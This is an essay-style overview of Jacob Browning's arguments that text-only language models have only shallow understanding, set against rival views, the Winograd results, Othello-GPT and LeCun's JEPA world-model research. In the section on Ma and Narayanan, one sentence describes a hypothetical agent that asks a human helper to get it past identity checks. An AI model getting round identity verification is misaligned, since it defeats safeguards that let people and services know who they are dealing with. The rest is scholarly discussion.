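# Jacob Browning on embodiment, world models and machine understanding

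## Who Jacob Browning is and what he argued before 2022

The philosopher Jacob Browning holds that human-like understanding rests on nonlinguistic knowledge, such as images, maps, skills and expectations about how objects behave. People and animals gain this knowledge by perceiving the world and acting in it. A system that learns from text alone gets only a shallow part of that knowledge, however fluently it writes.

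The bluntest statement of this view is *AI and the limits of language*, which Browning published in August 2022 with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Browning had already written two essays of his own on AI for Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, and in them he wrote more warmly about machines than readers of the 2022 essay might expect.

### Career and writings

Browning grew up in New Mexico, took a degree in religion at Pepperdine University and came to philosophy through Kant, Nietzsche and Kierkegaard. He spent years studying what perception contributes to thought before he asked what a machine without perception might be missing. He finished his doctorate at the New School for Social Research in New York in 2018, with a dissertation called *Inventing Perceptual Content: The Given from Kant to McDowell*. "The given" is philosophers' term for what the senses supply before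 any thinking takes place. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Jacob Browning*, he traced ideas about perception from Kant through nineteenth-century psychology to twentieth-century analytic philosophy.

Browning (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a visiting post in brain and cognitive science at MIT in 2019, a postdoctoral post at New York University's Center for Data Science from 2019 to 2021, and a visiting post in the university's computer science department from 2021 to 2024. He joined Baruch College, part of the City University of New York, as a substitute assistant professor in 2025. In spring 2026, on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, he recalled that researchers in LeCun's lab at New York University wanted to build something with the intelligence of a cat, while those in Boston wanted to match a three-year-old. Neither goal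 requires much ability to write. Browning wrote the two early essays alone, but while working among these scientists.

Much of his published work is on the history of philosophy, especially Kant. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists most of his writings on AI. He and LeCun wrote three Noema essays together (*What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* and the essay on language in 2022, *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms* in 2023) and one journal paper, *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). He wrote the early Noema pieces alone, as well as a 2021 essay for Public Seminar on what computers can explain about human learning. He was also the sole author of *Personhood and AI* (2023) and *Getting it Right* (2024), both about the limits of language models. His 2023 talk at New York University was titled "Yes, Language Models Need Sensory Grounding".

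PhilPeople's *Baruch College (CUNY) Department of Philosophy* page lists Browning's newest papers, all from 2026. He wrote *AI and the Dangers of False Friends* alone, a paper on apparently irrational AI with Mark Theunissen, and one on computational models of the brain with Zed Adams, his former dissertation adviser. The page also lists his chapter *Intentionality All-Stars Redux*, on whether language models know what they are talking about, as forthcoming from Oxford University Press.

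### The terms of the debate

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections. It is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Given "she put the kettle", it will rate "on" as a likely continuation. A multimodal model handles images, audio or video as well as text, so someone can photograph the inside of a fridge and ask what to cook.

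Sensory grounding is a connection between words and what they stand for, made through perception. A child who has bitten into a lemon has sensory grounding for the word "sour". Embodiment also requires a body through which a system perceives and acts. Someone who has watched a lot of cyclists has sensory grounding for the word "bicycle", but nobody learns to balance on one by watching. The distinction matters because a camera can give a machine some sensory grounding without giving it a body.

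A world model is an internal model that lets a system predict what will happen, including what would happen if it acted. On the AITEC podcast, Browning gives the example of predicting whether the things on a table will fall if you kick it. Most people can answer without equations or kicking the table by using intuitive physics, the everyday understanding that objects persist, fall, collide and block one another.

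### Learning without a mind

Noema published *Learning Without Thinking* on December 29, 2020 (Browning's CV lists it as "Learning without Thought"). OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early LLM, about six months earlier.

Browning argues against an old assumption that a learner has to think first. He defines learning as getting better at a task over time. Enlightenment philosophers often thought reasoning drove this improvement, as when someone turns shapes over in their head until they see why a geometric proof works. Browning sides with sceptics such as David Hume and David Hartley, who thought human learning was closer to the way an animal forms associations. His cat comes running when it hears the can opener or anything that sounds like one, so it has probably linked a noise with food rather than worked out what can openers do.

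Browning then describes learning without a learner. In Adam Smith's account of markets, millions of dealings between strangers distribute resources in a way nobody planned, and in Darwin's account of evolution, chance events add up to complex organs that nobody designed. Browning argues that machine learning works in the same general way. It needs many trials, some way to vary the response between trials, and some indication of whether a response fits the task better or worse. This procedure doesn't require consciousness or reasoning, but it does require an enormous amount of failure. Browning cites the 30 million trials behind "move 37", the move with which AlphaGo unsettled the Go champion Lee Sedol. No human would have played it, mostly because moves like it usually lose.

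GPT-3 is Browning's main example. He describes its training as hiding words in millions of texts, making the machine guess them and telling it how far off it was. (GPT-3 actually guesses the next word, not a hidden one in the middle, but this doesn't affect his argument.) He writes that a system that learns this way "adapts to the world of text itself", meaning the statistical patterns in how people use symbols, and not to the world the symbols are about. In ecological terms, he says, humans occupy the niche of social beings who use language for all sorts of purposes, while GPT-3 occupies a niche made of signs.

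That passage would fit into the 2022 essay with LeCun, but in 2020 Browning used it to defend GPT-3. Critics complained that GPT-3 didn't understand what it was talking about. He agreed, but didn't think this counted against the model. He thought that mocking it for not being human overlooked how good it was at producing plausible text for almost any occasion, including undergraduate philosophy papers. He was more critical of the Turing test, which treats human-like conversation as a sign of intelligence. He thought the test came from a failure of imagination, because it assumed that only something with a human-like mind could handle language. In *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think*, Noema's editor-in-chief, Nathan Gardels, fairly read the 2020 essay as good news about machines.

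Still, two passages in it point towards the later view. In one, Browning imagines a map of every possible kind of learning. Life on Earth covers a small territory and humans are a dot, because evolution can only build on what already exists. Dinosaurs could evolve into birds, for example, but not into cephalopods. On this account, human mental capacities could only have come by way of "the brains, physical bodies and sense-modalities of primates".

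If that is right, one would not expect a machine with no body or senses to arrive at a human mind. But Browning concluded that engineers shouldn't try to retrace the human route, and should let machines develop in ways no organism has. The passage is also too weak to support his later view, because it is a claim about how human capacities came about, and the history of a capacity doesn't settle what it takes to have it. Vertebrate eyes, for example, evolved under water but work well on land. To show that a machine without a body must lack something, Browning would have to say what can be learned through a body but not from text, and in 2020 he hadn't yet tried.

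In the other passage, Browning considers why anything has a mind if learning doesn't require one. He suggests that minds reduce the number of trials a creature needs. A creature that can simulate a dangerous jump doesn't have to risk its life attempting it. One that grasps a necessary connection can skip attempts that could never work, and creatures that communicate and teach can spare each other their mistakes. He proposes building machines with similar abilities, including machines with "internal models" that could simulate trials. These are effectively world models, though he doesn't call them that. His reason for wanting them is practical. A Go program can lose millions of games without harm, but a car can't learn about cliffs through repeated failure. I think this argument holds up better than the appeal to primate bodies.

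### Common sense as a skill

Six months later, on June 29, 2021, Noema published a second essay by Browning, *Making Common Sense*, about what a machine's knowledge might consist of. Browning starts from John Haugeland, a philosopher of AI on whom he had co-edited a book. Haugeland had argued that machines lacked the human ability to describe a picture, or to imagine a scene from a description, because this takes worldly experience and skill. Then OpenAI released two multimodal models that seemed to do both. CLIP could connect pictures with descriptions, and DALL-E could make pictures from descriptions.

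Browning borrows Haugeland's division of representations into three kinds. Logical representations, such as sentences and musical scores, pick out discrete facts. Iconic representations, such as photographs, maps and recordings, have elements that make sense only in relation to one another. A mountain on a map, for example, must have a position relative to everything else on the map. Distributed representations are the kind that neural networks and brains use, and Haugeland suggested thinking of them as representing skills.

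Browning uses highway driving to explain how a skill can represent something. The network brakes or steers in response to certain visual patterns, such as lane markers and the distance to the next car, but nothing inside it looks like a car or describes a road. It ignores the colour of the cars because colour makes no difference to what it should do. In this sense, a system's representations suit its tasks. The drawback is that the network may have no representation of something rare, such as a deer in the road. One then hopes that it treats the deer like other obstacles and brakes. Browning thinks biological networks have the same limitation.

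He then applies this to common sense. Twentieth-century AI researchers tended to picture it as a giant encyclopedia of beliefs, while an older philosophical tradition saw it as an inner model of the world where all the senses come together. Either way, someone has to consult it and pick out what is relevant, which is a large part of the problem common sense was supposed to solve. Browning points out that people usually mention common sense when someone lacks it and is behaving awkwardly, so he treats it as know-how. A dog has a dog's common sense because it does dog-like things well, with no database of sentences to consult.

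Browning wavers on whether CLIP and DALL-E have any common sense. DALL-E can't memorise one right picture for "football player evading a defender". It has to put clothed players on a field with the right ball for the sport, and leave out irrelevant things such as eagles and bikes. He grants that this suggests "something like common sense", but then partly withdraws the point because no living species would need a skill just for connecting captions with images.

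Part of his evidence for that narrowness is now out of date. He wrote that such systems were useless for captioning videos or making short movies. By September 2026, the TWIML AI Podcast's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026) was covering Marble, a system that generates navigable 3D worlds from images. His complaint about artificial tasks still holds, because a dog's skills serve its own life, while CLIP's task was chosen by engineers.

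Browning concludes that general intelligence is "a bundle of skills" and that machine understanding is not all-or-nothing. This is slightly at odds with what he wrote later. If understanding accumulates skill by skill, a text-only system presumably has some, a system with images has more, and it isn't obvious where human-like understanding begins. He also no longer discusses the "internal models" of 2020. The only inner models he discusses in 2021 are the giant ones that a central reasoner would have to consult, and he doesn't believe in those. The two essays are compatible, since a driver can foresee a skid without consulting a giant inner model, but Browning left that connection for later.

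### Human-like understanding and machine intelligence

These arguments do not rule out intelligent or useful machines. In the 2020 essay, Browning called it needlessly reductive to count human learning as the only real kind. He also doesn't rely on the best-known argument against machine understanding, John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding any Chinese. In an August 2025 *APA Member Interview* on the Blog of the APA, he gave it as an example of people having bad intuitions.

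On the AITEC podcast, Browning was pessimistic about LLMs in particular, but he expected that some kind of AI would eventually have a mind. He was willing to say that LLMs understand in a "really loose sense", meaning that they are competent with language. He denies that this competence amounts to understanding the world as people do.

A model that writes working software or proves a theorem counts against Browning's claim only if the task requires the sort of knowledge people get from seeing and handling things. His claim is therefore narrower than the claim that machines can't be intelligent, which either result would challenge. It is also harder to test, because someone has to say which tasks need that knowledge before finding out whether a model can do them.

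## Why Browning thinks language alone gives only shallow understanding

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. Browning and LeCun opened *AI and the limits of language* with the uproar that followed, but they were more interested in why LLMs kept beating tests that researchers had designed to measure common sense, and then gave people nonsense or dangerous advice. They thought the problem was language rather than AI.

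### The argument in steps

Their target is an old view of knowledge, on which knowing something means having the right sentence in mind and seeing how it connects with other true sentences. Early AI researchers' encyclopedias of beliefs rested on this view. Browning and LeCun think it also lies behind the Turing test, since a machine that always produced the right sentence would then have all the knowledge there is to have. Their own argument goes like this:

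1. Every way of representing something compresses it, and so leaves something out. A musical score, a recording of the piece and the skill of playing it hold different information about the same music.
2. Language is good at picking out separate objects, their properties and the relations between them. It is bad at irregular shapes, motion, the brushwork of a painting or the movements needed to surf a wave. Pictures and trained skills cope with these, but they have gaps of their own: nobody can paint "either Picasso or Twombly".
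3. People understand each other's sentences because they already share a lot of knowledge that isn't in sentences. "The box was in the pen" could be about a writing pen or a playpen, and the words don't settle which.
4. A system trained only on text therefore gets a small part of human knowledge, the part that people have managed to put into words.
5. That part can be about anything, from love to astrophysics, so the system can talk about anything. But its understanding is shallow, because being able to talk about a thing is different from being able to deal with it.

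The first two steps reuse Haugeland's division of representations from Browning's 2021 essay, this time to explain what a machine can't get from reading.

Browning and LeCun grant LLMs "some genuine understanding". A puzzle usually has only a few right answers and countless wrong ones, so a system that has to predict the answer does better if it learns to work it out. They think this is how LLMs learned to explain jokes, solve word problems and retell stories, and they have little patience with people who refuse to apply the word "understanding" to machines. But they consider this understanding shallow, and compare LLMs to students who repeat a professor's jargon without knowing what it is about.

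The argument is weakest where it goes from how people understand sentences to what a machine can learn from them. People certainly know things that they don't hold in sentences, but it doesn't follow that a machine can't work some of those things out from sentences. Browning and LeCun also can't say that an LLM contains only sentences, because they describe its knowledge, like human skills, as know-how spread through a network. The limit on its understanding therefore has to come from what the text it learns from contains.

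Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, name Browning and LeCun among the critics they are answering, and this is roughly the point they dispute. People use language to describe many objects and processes, so a model that predicts text well should recover some knowledge of the objects too. Nobody has written down everything a surfer has learned about balancing, but people have written a great deal about which things are heavy, round or fragile. We can find out how small the "small part" is only by examining what text-trained systems have learned, not by reflecting on the nature of language.

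### The test that was supposed to need common sense

Some evidence comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentence pairs with an ambiguous pronoun. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes it refer to the suitcase.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) explain why they thought nobody could pass their test by trickery. Its questions come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which flips the answer, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong. They also threw out pairs whose answers could be guessed from word statistics. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus, "fast" points to the racecar because the two words often occur together, so they replaced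 the racecar with a delivery truck. They thought the remaining pairs required knowledge of the situation, such as that things don't fit when they are too big or their container is too small.

They first claimed that anything answering a series of these questions correctly "is thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They immediately weakened this to say that such a system would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. Browning and LeCun quote the strong claim in their 2022 essay but omit the weaker one, which makes the later embarrassment look a little worse than it was.

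Still, the rise in scores reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) was embarrassing. Guessing gets 50%, and people should get close to 100%. At a 2016 competition, no system did much better than guessing. In May 2019, Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, using a language model already trained on large amounts of text. By November, another team had reached 90.1%. That is short of the original bar, but two of the test's three designers co-wrote the paper calling it a defeat. They also accepted that solving the sentences is no substitute for common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow task without advancing machine understanding.

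In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) argue that the challenge seemed to measure common sense only because its designers held a particular view of how understanding a sentence relates to knowing about the world. That view goes back to symbolic AI and early computational theories of the mind, and most LLM researchers reject it. Without that view, working out what "it" refers to seems to test only competence with language. Browning and LeCun conclude more generally that any test conducted in language is unlikely to reveal much about common sense or genuine intelligence.

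Some later evidence fits their diagnosis. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased sentences from WinoGrande, a much larger test of the same kind from 2019, without changing the situations they described. Every model tested did worse on the paraphrases, across all the paper's categories of common-sense knowledge, and memorised answers did not explain the whole drop. A system that understood why the trophy won't fit in the suitcase should still answer correctly when the sentence is reworded.

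Still, the diagnosis is in some tension with the 2022 essay, where Browning and LeCun stress that reading depends on background knowledge and cite research showing that schoolchildren's comprehension depends mainly on how much they already know about the topic. If LLMs can sort out ambiguous sentences without nonlinguistic knowledge, then such knowledge explains how people read, but reading doesn't require it. Browning and LeCun partly anticipate this objection by saying that LLMs use clues from the surrounding text instead. That reply saves the argument, but it means comprehension can't be used as evidence for it.

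Testing is also a problem. The essay ends by saying that anyone who deals with LLMs at length will notice how little they know, but that judgment itself comes from conversation. One can defend treating failures as more telling than successes, since someone who can't say what a carburetor does probably doesn't understand engines, while someone who can may only have read about them. But then evidence that LLMs lack some kind of knowledge has to come from tasks outside text, and the essay doesn't report any.

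### Claims about 2022 systems that no longer hold

Browning and LeCun claim that, in principle, a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it is trained. They support this partly with observations about the LLMs of the time, but those observations have not held up well.

Browning and LeCun wrote that LLMs had the attention span and memory of "roughly a paragraph". This was too low even then, since GPT-3 could take in about 1,500 words at a time. Leading models in 2026 can take in several hundred thousand, so one can no longer confuse a chatbot by contradicting what one told it a few minutes earlier, at least in the simple form Browning and LeCun describe. They inferred from the short memory that a coherent view of the world was far beyond such systems, but that premise is no longer true. Their claim that language alone can in principle give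 only shallow understanding is unaffected, because the longer memory still holds only text.

They also wrote that an LLM could explain long division without being able to do it. Models now do it by writing out the steps or passing the problem to another program. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite Toolformer, a language model that taught itself to use outside tools, as evidence that LLMs perform better once they can act on something and get a result back. They also cite a system that made mathematical discoveries by using LLMs to search through possible programs.

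Long division was a strange example to choose. The procedure consists of writing symbols according to rules, so a model's failure at it had little to do with lacking eyes or hands. The failure did show a gap between explaining and doing, but more practice with symbols could close it. Surfing is a much better example of what Browning and LeCun had in mind, because a longer memory or a calculator doesn't help with it.

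### Perception, action or a body

Many of the essay's examples involve only perception. A listener can sit still and hear in a recording what the score leaves out. Maps and IKEA's wordless instructions are just pictures. Other examples require more than perception, such as the precise movements an apprentice learns by imitating a skilled craftsman. Near the end, Browning and LeCun attribute people's deep understanding to watching the world, exploring it, experimenting in it and dealing with other people, and say that LLMs have "no stable body or abiding world to be sentient of".

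Their general argument supports sensory grounding at most, and embodiment only for particular skills. If text leaves things out, a learner needs some other source, and which source depends on what is missing. A learner can find out what a Twombly looks like by looking at one. Acting helps someone learn what would have happened if they had pushed instead of pulled, although they can learn some of this by watching others. Only the knowledge involved in skills like surfing seems to depend on having a body, and on that body being of a suitable kind.

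Ma and Narayanan make a similar distinction but argue for it differently. They define grounding as a consistent tie between symbols and things outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, a grasp of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Prediction needs no grounding, they say, as LLMs show. The other three do, because an agent must tell better outcomes from worse ones and see what its actions change. But they argue that a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of that, so the agent doesn't need a body. They imagine an agent on the internet that must earn a certain sum by a deadline. It sells code fixes, builds small paid tools, checks which brings in more, and asks a human helper to get it past identity checks.

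Browning could accept nearly all of this. The agent's grounding comes from payments and web pages, so it isn't sensory in his sense, and Ma and Narayanan separate intelligence in general from the human kind. They take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning. They answer the objection that physical intuition needs a body by saying that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. They add that a machine could in theory learn it from images and sound, though having a body may be the only practical way. The concession that a body may be needed in practice is the most important part of the paper for someone interested in human-like understanding, since intuitive physics is a large part of what people understand.

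### The NYU debate

On 24 March 2023, Browning argued that language models need sensory grounding, at a public debate held before a conference on the philosophy of deep learning. *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, lists LeCun, the psychologist Brenden Lake and Browning as the speakers for "yes". Their opponents were the philosopher David Chalmers, the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan.

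The two sides were closer than the billing suggests. In his slides for the evening, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) answered that LLMs don't need sensory grounding to think and understand in general, or to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. He said they arguably do need it for some sorts of understanding, such as understanding redness or how to ride a bike. Asked whether current LLMs understand, he replied "mu", the Zen answer that declines the question. He thought that what remains of the question is partly verbal once one separates behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding.

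On the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 164 Gary Lupyan*), Lupyan questioned where a grounding requirement would stop. He found it odd to suppose that a system with no grounding has no meaning at all, but gains meaning once someone adds a little. This is a good objection to an all-or-nothing view. It is a weaker objection to Browning's view, because he had written in 2021 that understanding comes in degrees, but it still raises the question of how much grounding would turn shallow understanding into deep understanding.

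In a blog post that night, *my question on the debate on whether language models require sensory grounding* (2023), an audience member complained that nobody had clearly defined understanding and that the event felt like a series of separate talks. The complaint seems fair, because Browning could be right about riding a bike and Chalmers right about arithmetic without either answering the other.

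### Chalmers's thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) quotes the remark about bodies and abiding worlds as one of several expressions of a common worry about LLMs. One version of this worry is that language models have no genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses, which they lack. Chalmers, who thanks Browning for comments on the paper, argues against the claim that genuine thought requires senses.

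Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described an earlier version of the idea, a man floating in empty air with his sight covered and his limbs apart, who still knows that he exists. Chalmers's thinker starts with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems coherent, and Chalmers holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

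He then looks for a reason to think that thought must involve sensing. Perhaps all concepts are built partly from sensory experience, or all thought depends on the body or on links to the environment. In each case he finds the weak version plausible but not the strong one. For instance, the concept of red probably involves sensing, but the concept of two probably doesn't. He admits that these quick arguments aren't conclusive and that someone might yet discover a hidden nature of thinking that ties it to the senses. Even so, the burden of proof now seems to lie with anyone who says that thought must involve sensing.

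Browning and LeCun allowed that LLMs have some genuine understanding, but thought they lacked concrete and practical knowledge. Chalmers finds deficits in much the same places. His pure thinker can't fully possess concepts such as red, painful or loud, or perhaps walking and dancing, and it may grasp space only as mathematics. Language helps it a lot, because it can then refer to Barack Obama or to water through a community of speakers who have encountered them. But it still knows red only as Mary does, the scientist in a thought experiment who has learned all the physical facts about colour inside a black-and-white room.

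So if Chalmers's argument works, it refutes the claim that thought requires sensing, but not Browning's claim. The two still disagree about how much nonlinguistic understanding matters. Browning and LeCun consider it the more basic kind of understanding and think it is what makes language useful. Chalmers suspects that its absence makes little difference to most cognitive tasks.

### What text-trained models know about colour and space

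Studies by Pavlick and colleagues bear directly on that disagreement. Chalmers reports that, in these studies, models trained on text about colours or spatial directions arranged those concepts internally in nearly the same way as models that also had images. For example, orange might lie between red and yellow, and left opposite right. He adds that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt a text-only model's representations for controlling a body, with only brief extra training.

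This is harder for Browning to accommodate than the pure thinker. He and LeCun wrote that text is the wrong kind of thing for approximating deep understanding. If a text-trained model already has most of the structure of colour and direction, text carries more of the supposedly nonlinguistic knowledge than they allowed, and their "small part" is too small. But this structure is only part of understanding. A person blind from birth can know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and still can't pick out the orange cup by looking. The text-only model also needed the extra training before it could control anything.

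How much the structure matters depends on what we mean by understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, distinguish accounts that equate understanding with having the right internal model from accounts that equate it with being able to do the right things. Pavlick's finding is direct evidence of understanding on the first kind of account. Browning and LeCun explain shallow understanding by what a system can't do, so for them a good internal model is only a promising sign.

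A larger comparison is less favourable to text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and LLM ratings of about 4,442 word concepts on many dimensions, including their links with the senses and bodily movement. Models without grounding matched people on features unrelated to sensing and moving, but did not recover the sensory and motor ones. Browning and LeCun's account of language would predict this gap. The result needn't contradict Pavlick, because a model can place colours correctly relative to one another and still misjudge how closely an object is linked with touch or with using one's hands. But ratings are also answers to questions in words, so by Browning and LeCun's own reasoning about the Winograd test, they are an indirect measure of whether a person or a machine could handle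 the object.

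## What Browning means by a world model and how it relates to LeCun's research

On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Browning argues that LLMs lack a coherent world model. For him, such a model includes predicting what other agents will do, knowing that a plant dies if nobody waters it, and planning for situations that have never occurred, as well as intuitive physics. The model can be rough. Children have what he calls a "noisy Newtonian model", which gets some details wrong but is right about most things.

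Browning also cares how a system makes its predictions. He wants it to treat objects and space as separate, so that its predictions allow for any object to be somewhere else and for space to work the same way everywhere. A system could predict well for a while without this by memorising particular arrangements, but its predictions would fail when someone rearranged the objects.

Browning picked up the question from the scientists he worked among in New York and Boston, but the idea is much older. Jiang (2026) starts *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of the field, with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality and of their own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives in advance. Browning made a similar point in 2020 about simulating a dangerous jump. AI researchers haven't always liked the idea. Quanta Magazine recounts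 that by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on inner models, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Browning was closer to Brooks in his 2021 essay, where he was suspicious of giant inner models, but is closer to Craik in the podcast.

### The couch and the Othello board

Browning uses two examples to argue that training on text doesn't reliably produce a world model. The first is a puzzle from a 2022 paper about how to get a couch onto a roof without using the stairs or a pulley. A language model suggested inflating the couch so it would float up. Another suggestion was to lower it from a truck bed, which would require getting the truck above the roof first. Browning sees a certain logic in these answers, because people do inflate things to make them rise, and if you can't raise something you might lower it. The plans are physically absurd even though the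 words fit together.

The puzzle is a good illustration but weak evidence. We can't infer from a few bad answers by a 2022 model how often such models failed then, let alone how models perform in 2026. A good answer now would also be weak evidence, because the puzzle has circulated for years.

The second example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. The researchers did not give the model the rules or a picture of the board.

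While such a model runs, its internal state is a list of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a much smaller model, to guess from those numbers whether a given square is black, white or empty. If the probe does well on games it wasn't trained on, the numbers must carry information about the board. Li and colleagues found that they did, and *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) calls this result a landmark. A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so Li and colleagues also altered the numbers to make the probe read a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

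Later work produced evidence on both sides. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe worked if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Adam Karvonen and colleagues then examined how the network computes the state of the board, and described its method as a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover certain arrangements of discs.

Browning has this last finding in mind when he calls the result convoluted. A sensible model would record that square F4 is black. As he describes it, Othello-GPT instead memorises which arrangements of surrounding discs mean that F4 is black. He compares this to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly elaborate way, and expects it to fail if anyone changes the setup. A 2024 study that Jiang describes fits his worry. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York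 taxi journeys. It could give reasonable routes but did badly when they required a detour, which a driver with a mental map of the city could easily handle.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from Othello-GPT. Gupta and Pruthi quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who found it a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued for this view more generally. He calls text "a projection of the world" and thinks a network that learns to predict text also learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind it. Mitchell (2025) contrasts his view with Browning and LeCun's in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*.

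Browning's earlier work makes it hard for him to dismiss the Othello result, because a bag of heuristics is similar to the "bundle of skills" he equated with general intelligence in 2021. He can still object that these particular heuristics are brittle, but researchers can test how well they cope with change.

Othello is also an odd test of Browning's claim about language, because the list of moves leaves out nothing about the board. If Othello-GPT's model of the board is inaccurate, the fault lies in the training method or the network, and visual input wouldn't obviously help. An accurate model wouldn't show that text about couches contains everything one needs to know about couches. The taxi study has a similar limitation, although real streets contain plenty that directions omit.

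### How LeCun wants machines to learn a world model

LeCun defines a world model more formally in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. The model takes an estimate of the state of the world at one moment and a possible action, and predicts the next state. The system can then look for a series of actions that leads to a goal state. This definition covers both a cat judging a leap and a chemist choosing an intervention in a reaction, so it is broader than Browning's notion of a world model as an everyday understanding of objects and agents.

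LeCun thought for years that machines would learn how the world works by predicting video. A system that could predict what happens next would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. To his surprise, prediction worked first for text. He explains the difference by the number of possibilities. A model can't be certain which word comes next, but there are finitely many words, so it can give each one a probability. It can't usefully do that for every possible frame of a video. A model that tries to predict every pixel has to predict the position of every leaf on a tree, which is mostly unpredictable and seldom matters.

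His answer is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. Suppose *x* is a video clip with parts blanked out and *y* is the complete clip. An encoder turns *x* into a representation, a list of numbers that can leave out detail. A predictor uses it to guess the representation of *y*. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the real thing:

$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert$$

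Here *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor (which also receives the positions of the missing parts), and *Ē* is a second encoder that produces the target. The predictor doesn't have to fill in the leaves, because the representation can omit them. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

If the encoder ignores its input and gives the same output for every clip, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. In *V-JEPA 2*, their video version of the design, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) prevent it with two measures. They don't let training adjust the target encoder directly to make the prediction easier, and they set the target encoder to follow a running average of the main encoder's settings, so the target changes slowly.

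This works in practice, but a constant output would still score zero, the best possible value, on the formula. LeCun and Randall Balestriero advertised a 2025 variant, LeJEPA, as "provable" and free of such heuristics. They and David Klindt then asked a further question in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026). Researchers are still working on collapse. *MotionJEPA* (September 2026) proposes a way to stop it from affecting how features change over time.

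### From watching video to moving a robot

Assran, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, with no information about anyone's actions. They then tested the encoder with probes, the same kind of tool Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT. The encoder scored 77.3% on a test of recognising motion. On a test of predicting what someone in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7% when allowed five guesses, a 44% relative improvement on the previous best model.

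After the first stage, V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a video but could not account for a robot's actions. For the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. Each frame came with seven numbers for the gripper's position, its angle and how far open it was. The change in those numbers between frames served as the action. The new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the current one and the action.

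That is enough for planning. Someone gives the system a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a representation. The system samples many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and measures how far each predicted result is from the goal. It keeps the best sequences, samples more like them, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out only the first action, and the system takes a new picture and plans again.

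The team tried this on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tasks, the arm got within 4 cm of its target each time. It could also pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, without any training on those tasks. But for picking and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. The first showed the gripper holding the object, and the second showed the object near its destination. They also fixed in advance how many steps the system spent on each picture. The researchers had therefore worked out the order of events, which is a large part of planning. A cat that wants to get on top of the fridge has to work out for itself that it should jump on the counter first.

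V-JEPA 2.1 followed in 2026. According to its paper's title, it has better "dense features", which are representations that keep more detail about each part of a scene.

### LeCun's forecast and his company

In 2023 LeCun predicted that people would abandon autoregressive models within five years. These models, which include most LLMs, produce text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the ones before it. Notes on one of his talks that year, *Objective-Driven AI*, record his main mathematical argument. If each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is entirely right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1% and *n* is 500, that chance is less than 1%.

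The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that an answer never recovers from one. The second assumption fails when a model checks its work and corrects an error. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun instead lists three limitations of LLMs: the unpredictability of the physical world, the lack of a world model to plan with, and the endless questions that training hasn't covered.

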